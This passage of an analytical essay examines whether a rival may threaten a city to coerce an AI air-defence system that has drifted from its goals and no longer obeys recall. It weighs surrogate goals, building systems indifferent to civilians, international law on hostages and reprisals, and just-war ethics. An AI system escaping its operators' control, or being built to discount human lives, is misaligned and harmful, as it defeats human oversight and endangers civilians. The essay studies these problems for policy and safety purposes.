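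Oesterheld and colleagues mention combining the two ideas by making an agent less likely to give in to threats against what its owner really values, while it still gives in to threats against the surrogate. A rival that understood this would have a strong reason to threaten the building instead of the city. But a rival that had never heard of the surrogate, or didn't believe in it, would threaten the city and face a system that was less willing to back down.

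An AI that never gives in to threats may be easy to build. Some of the models that Oesterheld and colleagues tried never gave in until the researchers rewrote the prompt, though the researchers were unsure whether never giving in was a reasonable strategy. Persuading a rival that the AI will refuse is harder, because an AI that visibly cares about the city might give in after all.

### Systems that care less

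Armed forces might conclude that it is simpler to build a system that does not care about civilians and is only constrained from harming people itself. A rival could not coerce such a system by threatening civilians, so its designers would not need a surrogate, an inspection or a reputation for refusing. A force whose system did care about civilians would be vulnerable to threats that a less caring competitor could ignore, as the Chetniks were in Serbia. If several states reasoned this way, each would have a motive to make its systems slightly more indifferent than the others'.

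Designers wouldn't have to remove the system's concern for people completely. The threat in the first air-defence example works only if the system gives each life a weight above 0.08, so a designer could make it immune to that threat by setting the weight at 0.07. But even when nobody was threatening it, the same system would let 14,000 people die to gain something worth only 1,000 lives at full weight, because it would count their deaths as 980.

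Yudkowsky's preferred design offers a more defensible reason for leaving human values out. He would have an early AI avoid all side effects except those its operators have approved, so that it never needs a full account of what people value or dread. But he proposed this to prevent extreme catastrophes, and a system built this way would still try to avoid killing people. That would be closer to a constraint on its own actions than to indifference, but such a constraint would give an air-defence system no reason to shoot down a missile aimed at a crowded district.

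The military argument for making the system care less about the population is also weaker than it looks. While the system obeys orders, its indifference doesn't protect the country from blackmail, because the rival can threaten the government, which still cares about its people. Indifference helps only after the system has drifted from its intended goals, and by then concern for the population may be the only one left. Without that concern, the system would have less reason to spare the home state's people, and the rival would have one fewer way to restrain it without attacking it.

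A force that fears blackmail could also keep its system's concern for people and have the system refuse to give in to threats. If rivals believe it will refuse, this protects against blackmail as well as indifference would. Rivals would find indifference easier to believe, but it protects the city only if they know about it, because a rival that wrongly thinks the system cares may still make the threat and carry it out. The government would therefore have to convince its enemies, and in doing so its own citizens, that the country's air defences do not care whether those citizens live.

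## The law and ethics of threatening civilians

A threat could deter the AI and still be illegal or wrong. If the rival destroyed a port city of a million people to punish a machine, it would commit a war crime. It is harder to say whether the rival may threaten to destroy the city, because most of the rules and arguments are based on the assumption that someone on the other side governs the threatened people or can call off the attacks.

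### What judges allowed in 1948

An American military tribunal in Nuremberg tried Field Marshal Wilhelm List and other German officers for reprisal killings in the Balkans, including those in Serbia. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reprints parts of the judgment. The judges ruled that an occupying army could take hostages and, as a last resort, shoot them. They called the killing of hostages a "barbarous relic of ancient times," but thought they had to apply the law as it stood, and no treaty forbade the practice.

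The army first had to try milder measures, such as curfews, identity passes and evacuations. It could shoot hostages only if it could not catch the attackers, it had published the hostages' names and a court had found that the conditions were met. The number shot also had to be in proportion to the offence, so the judges held that Hitler's fixed ratio of a hundred to one was unlawful in itself. After an ambush at Topola killed 22 Germans, the army shot Jews and Roma held in camps who had no connection with the attack, which the judges called "plain murder."

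They also required the population to have taken part in the offence, actively or passively. The army had no basis for taking hostages if bands from elsewhere had attacked without the knowledge of the local people or authorities, who therefore could not have prevented it. The residents of the port cannot prevent the system from firing. Their government could perhaps have done so by never deploying it, but the residents did not make that decision. Even the law of 1948, which allowed armies to shoot hostages, would probably not have allowed threatening these residents.

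### The Geneva Convention and the 1977 protocol

Eighteen months after the judgment, states adopted the Fourth Geneva Convention. Article 33 forbids collective penalties, intimidation and reprisals against the people the convention protects. It also forbids punishing anyone for an offence they did not personally commit. Article 34 forbids taking hostages, with no exception for last resorts. According to the encyclopedia article *Fourth Geneva Convention*, the Red Cross commentary objected that intimidating a population strikes at "guilty and innocent alike."

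These articles would have outlawed the shootings at Kragujevac, but they may not cover the port. The convention defines protected persons as civilians in the hands of a foreign party to the conflict or an occupying power. That definition includes Serbs under German occupation but not people living in their own country whom the rival can reach only with missiles.

Additional Protocol I of 1977 fills most of this gap because it covers enemy civilians wherever they live. Article 51, reprinted in Crimes of War's *Protection of the civilian population*, forbids attacks on civilians, including reprisals, and "acts or threats of violence" whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them. Destroying the port would clearly violate this article.

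The ban on terror threats applies less clearly. A state that threatens a city usually benefits from the residents' fear, because they may press their government to give in. The drifted system ignores the residents, so frightening them gives the rival no leverage over it. The rival could even send the ultimatum over a military data link without telling anyone in the city. Its lawyers could then argue that the threat's primary purpose was to influence software, not to spread terror.

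That defence would be weaker if the rival announced the threat publicly, hoping that panic would push the government into helping. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the ban in the case of General Stanislav Galić, whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. It held that spreading terror had to be the principal aim but not necessarily the only one.

### Hostages who are free to leave

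The 1979 International Convention Against the Taking of Hostages has 176 parties, according to the United Nations. It defines a hostage-taker as anyone who "seizes or detains" a person and threatens to kill, injure or continue to detain them in order to compel a third party to do something or refrain from it (FCDO, 1983).

The rival has threatened the residents but not seized them, and they can drive out of the city. The rival would come closer to detaining them if it mined the roads and blockaded the harbour. The International Criminal Court's definition of the war crime of hostage-taking is slightly broader because it also covers people "otherwise held hostage," but it is unclear whether that includes people living freely at home.

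The third party has to be a state, an international organization, a natural or juridical person, or a group of persons. An air-defence system is none of these, which is another gap that the drafters had no reason to foresee. A prosecutor could reply that the rival was also trying to compel the home government, but that would be hard to prove if the rival accepted that the government had lost control of the system.

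### When making the threat is unlawful

The broadest rule is that if using force in a given case would be illegal, for whatever reason, threatening to use it would be illegal too. The International Court of Justice (1996) set out this rule in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons for the UN General Assembly. It was interpreting Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The court applied the same reasoning to humanitarian law, the rules on how states may fight. No state in the case argued that it could lawfully threaten force that it could not lawfully use.

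This rule fits the ultimatum much better than the rules on hostages and terror do, because it applies whether or not the rival has detained anyone or wants to frighten civilians. Addressing the message to a machine makes little difference, since the missile would still hit another state's city. The rule also covers a bluff, because the court was concerned with a state's declared readiness to use force, not its private plans.

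The opinion is not binding, however, and the court avoided ruling on nuclear deterrence as a policy. The court found that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but only by its president's casting vote after the judges split seven to seven. It could not decide whether doing so would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake, a far more serious situation than losing aircraft near a border.

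Governments still threaten civilian targets. On 23 July 2026, President Trump said that the United States would destroy one bridge or power plant each time Iran shot at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. In March, Iran had answered an earlier threat against its power plants with one of its own, according to Human Rights Watch's *US, Iran Threaten Attacks on Civilian Infrastructure* (2026), which judged that American and Iranian leaders were threatening to violate the laws of war. Some bridges and power plants are lawful targets because armed forces use them, so these cases are less clear-cut than a threat to kill a city's residents. Still, they show that a state may ignore the rule when it thinks a threat will work.

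### The British and American positions on reprisals

The rival might claim that it was threatening a lawful reprisal. A reprisal is an otherwise illegal act meant to make an enemy stop violating the laws of war.

When Britain ratified Protocol I in 1998, it reserved a limited right to respond to an enemy's serious and deliberate attacks on civilians with measures that the protocol otherwise forbids. The statement, in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, requires a formal warning first and a decision at the highest level of government. The measures must be proportionate, comply with the Geneva Conventions and aim only to make the enemy stop its attacks.

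One of Britain's reservations, still listed in the treaty database of the UN agency WIPO, limits the protocol's new rules to conventional weapons. A rival with the same reservation could argue that Article 51 does not govern a nuclear threat, but the older customary rule against attacking civilians would still bind that rival. The nuclear states in the 1996 case either accepted that humanitarian law restricted them or did not dispute it.

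No state has objected to Britain's reservation on reprisals, but Lindsay Moir argues in *Reprisals Against Enemy Civilians, the Object and Purpose of Additional Protocol I* (Lieber Institute at West Point, 2024) that it is invalid. A state may not make a reservation that defeats a treaty's purpose, and he thinks attacking civilians defeats the purpose of a treaty meant to protect them. Britain could answer that the fear of reprisals protects its own civilians. Moir responds that reprisals lead to counter-reprisals, which make civilians on both sides less safe.

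The United States never ratified the protocol, but many of the protocol's rules bind non-members as custom, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Global News notes that the Pentagon's own manual forbids threats meant primarily to terrorize civilians. However, the United States rejects the protocol's ban on reprisals, saying the ban removes a deterrent that protects civilians. It holds that customary law still permits some reprisals if the state has checked the facts, tried other remedies, announced what it is doing and kept the response proportionate.

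The ultimatum would fail even that more permissive test. Shooting down military aircraft doesn't normally violate the laws of war, even if the state doing it had no right to start fighting, so there may be no violation to justify a reprisal. Attacking the rival's civilians would be a violation, but a reprisal is supposed to persuade the party responsible to obey the law, and the home government already wants the attacks to stop. A million deaths would also be out of proportion to almost anything an air-defence system could do.

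### Whether the home state is responsible

A soldier who disobeys orders while on duty still acts for his state. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility attribute the conduct of a state organ to the state even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The ICRC says a state is also responsible for armed groups under its "requisite control."

A drifted system is under nobody's control, so the rule for armed groups would not apply to it. The rule for soldiers might, if courts treated the system as part of the air force. Or they might treat it as equipment and ask whether the state was at fault for deploying it or failing to stop it. The state could plead *force majeure*, meaning that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event made it materially impossible to comply with the law. A state cannot use this excuse if it caused the situation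 or accepted the risk, so a state that skipped its recall tests would have trouble using it. If courts accepted the excuse easily, states would have more reason to pretend they had lost control.

The Corfu Channel case suggests that a state can also be responsible for failing to warn others of a danger it knows about. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. A home government that kept quiet about a failed recall would be in a similar position, but it would have a much stronger case if it immediately warned the rival and closed the airspace.

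Individual officers might be innocent even if the state is responsible. The 1948 tribunal said that a commanding general in occupied territory could not excuse himself by saying that a unit took its orders from someone else. But it acquitted Hermann Foertsch, List's chief of staff, who knew about the killings but had no command authority and had tried to get some orders withdrawn. An officer who tried and failed to shut down the system could make a similar defence.

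None of this makes the residents a lawful target. A state responsible for a violation must end it and compensate for the damage. Its citizens remain protected from attack even when it cannot end the violation.

### What the rival could lawfully do

The rival could attack the system. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* sets out the usual two-part test for a military target. The object must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. Radars and interceptor batteries that are shooting down aircraft easily meet both.

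The rival would also need a right to use force on the home state's territory. The simplest basis would be the home government's consent. Without it, the rival would have to claim self-defence, which must be necessary and proportionate. That claim would be weak if its aircraft had crossed the border without permission, or if it could avoid the danger by flying elsewhere. States disagree about whether self-defence permits force against an armed group that the state where it operates is unable to stop, and a runaway weapon would raise the same dispute.

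The rival could lawfully destroy the launchers, so it could also lawfully threaten to. But a system that cares about people might disregard that threat. Threatening the city would influence the system, but the law forbids it.

Even the harmless surrogate causes a legal problem, because an empty building in the desert is normally a civilian object, which the rival is also forbidden to bomb. The home state could probably solve this by consenting in advance to the building's destruction, though that would be an unusual treaty provision.

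### Intending to kill the innocent

Paul Ramsey, a Methodist theologian at Princeton, thought that a threat to do wrong is itself wrong if the person making it means it. In *The Just War* (1968), he imagined a holiday weekend with no deaths on the roads because every driver had found a baby tied to his front bumper. He said this would be no way to regulate traffic, even if everyone drove so carefully that no baby was hurt.

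Ramsey's objection does not depend on who controls the cars, so it applies fully to the port. If anything, the port is a worse case. Defenders of nuclear deterrence could say that citizens shared some responsibility for what their government did, especially in a democracy. That argument is weaker for the port's residents, who may have paid for the air-defence system through their taxes but did not pay for one that would disobey orders.

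Ramsey accepted threats against military forces, and thought that the civilian deaths such attacks would unavoidably cause could help to deter an enemy. The political philosopher Michael Walzer objected that a strategist who relies on those deaths is responsible for them. His objection matters here because some of the system's batteries may stand inside the port. A rival could claim to be threatening only the batteries, even if it had chosen them because the system would care about the people nearby. The threat would still rely on the prospect of civilian deaths to deter the system.

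In their 1983 pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace*, the US Catholic bishops also held that a deterrent strategy may not include an intention to kill the innocent. They still gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance, as a temporary policy on the way to disarmament. They noted official assurances that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such, but worried that planners had identified 60 military targets in Moscow alone.

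An ultimatum that names a city and its residents would not meet the bishops' conditions. The bishops also hoped deterrence would give governments time to negotiate, but no one can negotiate a drifted system's disarmament.

A leader who was bluffing would avoid Ramsey's objection, because he would not intend to kill anyone. But missile crews and commanders would have to be ready to carry out the order, and they might not know it was a bluff. The residents would bear the risk of an accident whether or not the leader was bluffing.

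### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argued that a political community may override civilians' right not to be attacked in a "supreme emergency", when it faces a danger that is both imminent and extreme, such as conquest by Nazi Germany. He thought this might have justified British bombing of German cities when Britain had no other way to fight back, but not the bombing that continued after the danger had passed. He also held that leaders who kill the innocent in a supreme emergency still do wrong and must bear the guilt.

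Walzer believed nuclear weapons had made the emergency permanent, so he reluctantly accepted deterrence. He also thought it mattered that the threatened people could still live normally. Soviet citizens mostly did, but residents who learned that their city would be destroyed if a malfunctioning machine fired again would probably flee.

Losing some aircraft does not threaten a community's existence, and the rival could stop flying near the border. If the system were about to launch nuclear missiles at the rival's cities, the danger might be great enough. The rival would still need good reason to think that the threat would work, and it would have poor evidence of what the system valued, whereas Churchill's government at least knew that it was bombing the country it was fighting.

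### Kavka's paradox

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka questioned the principle that it is always wrong to intend a wrong act. Suppose a leader can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention will very likely prevent the attack, so he will probably never have to act on it. Kavka concluded that forming this intention could be right, even though retaliating would be wrong if the attack came anyway.

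The intention to retaliate is also difficult for a good leader to form. He knows he would have no good reason to retaliate once deterrence had failed, so he cannot sincerely intend to. He might first have to become a worse person. Friedman's advice to King Stephen, that he should be the sort of man who would hang the boy, has the same drawback.

Kavka limited the paradox to cases in which the threatened harm is about as large as the harm it prevents, or smaller. The ultimatum over the port falls far short of this condition because it threatens a million residents to protect a few aircrews. Kavka also assumed that the threat would very likely succeed, which is easier to believe when the target is a government with known interests than when it is software that may not understand the message.

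The paradox would apply if the system were about to destroy a city of similar size and the rival had strong evidence that a threat would stop it. Kavka's argument doesn't require the hostages to control the attacker. Their helplessness makes the threat more unfair, but it doesn't change the number of people the threat might save.

### Whether the threat could save more lives

Someone who cares only about outcomes could say that all these objections are beside the point if fewer people die. To test this, suppose that the threat has an 80 percent chance of stopping the system. Take the chances of a strike on the port from the worked scenario, 5 percent if the system complies and 30 percent if it does not, and assume that without the threat the rival would leave the port alone. The overall chance of a strike is then

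0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10

which means 100,000 expected deaths in a city of a million. If the system would otherwise kill 200 aircrew, the threat saves 160 of them on average, at a cost of 100,000 residents. It breaks even only if the system would otherwise kill 125,000 people.

Now suppose the system would otherwise kill a million people in the rival's own cities. The threat reduces expected deaths by 700,000, to 200,000 in those cities and 100,000 in the port. It would be hard to tell the people saved that the threat should never have been made.

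But the rival must also compare the threat with its other options. If attacking the batteries had a 75 percent chance of stopping the system and would kill 5,000 people nearby, the expected death toll would be 255,000. That is lower than the expected toll from the threat, and the attack may well be lawful. The case for threatening the port therefore depends on the rival being unable to find or destroy the batteries and being fairly sure what the system values.

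The residents might even welcome the threat if the system's firing were likely to start a war that would destroy the port anyway, since a threat that stopped the firing could make them safer. However, the rival deserves little credit for protecting them from its own missiles, because it could protect them better by promising not to fire.
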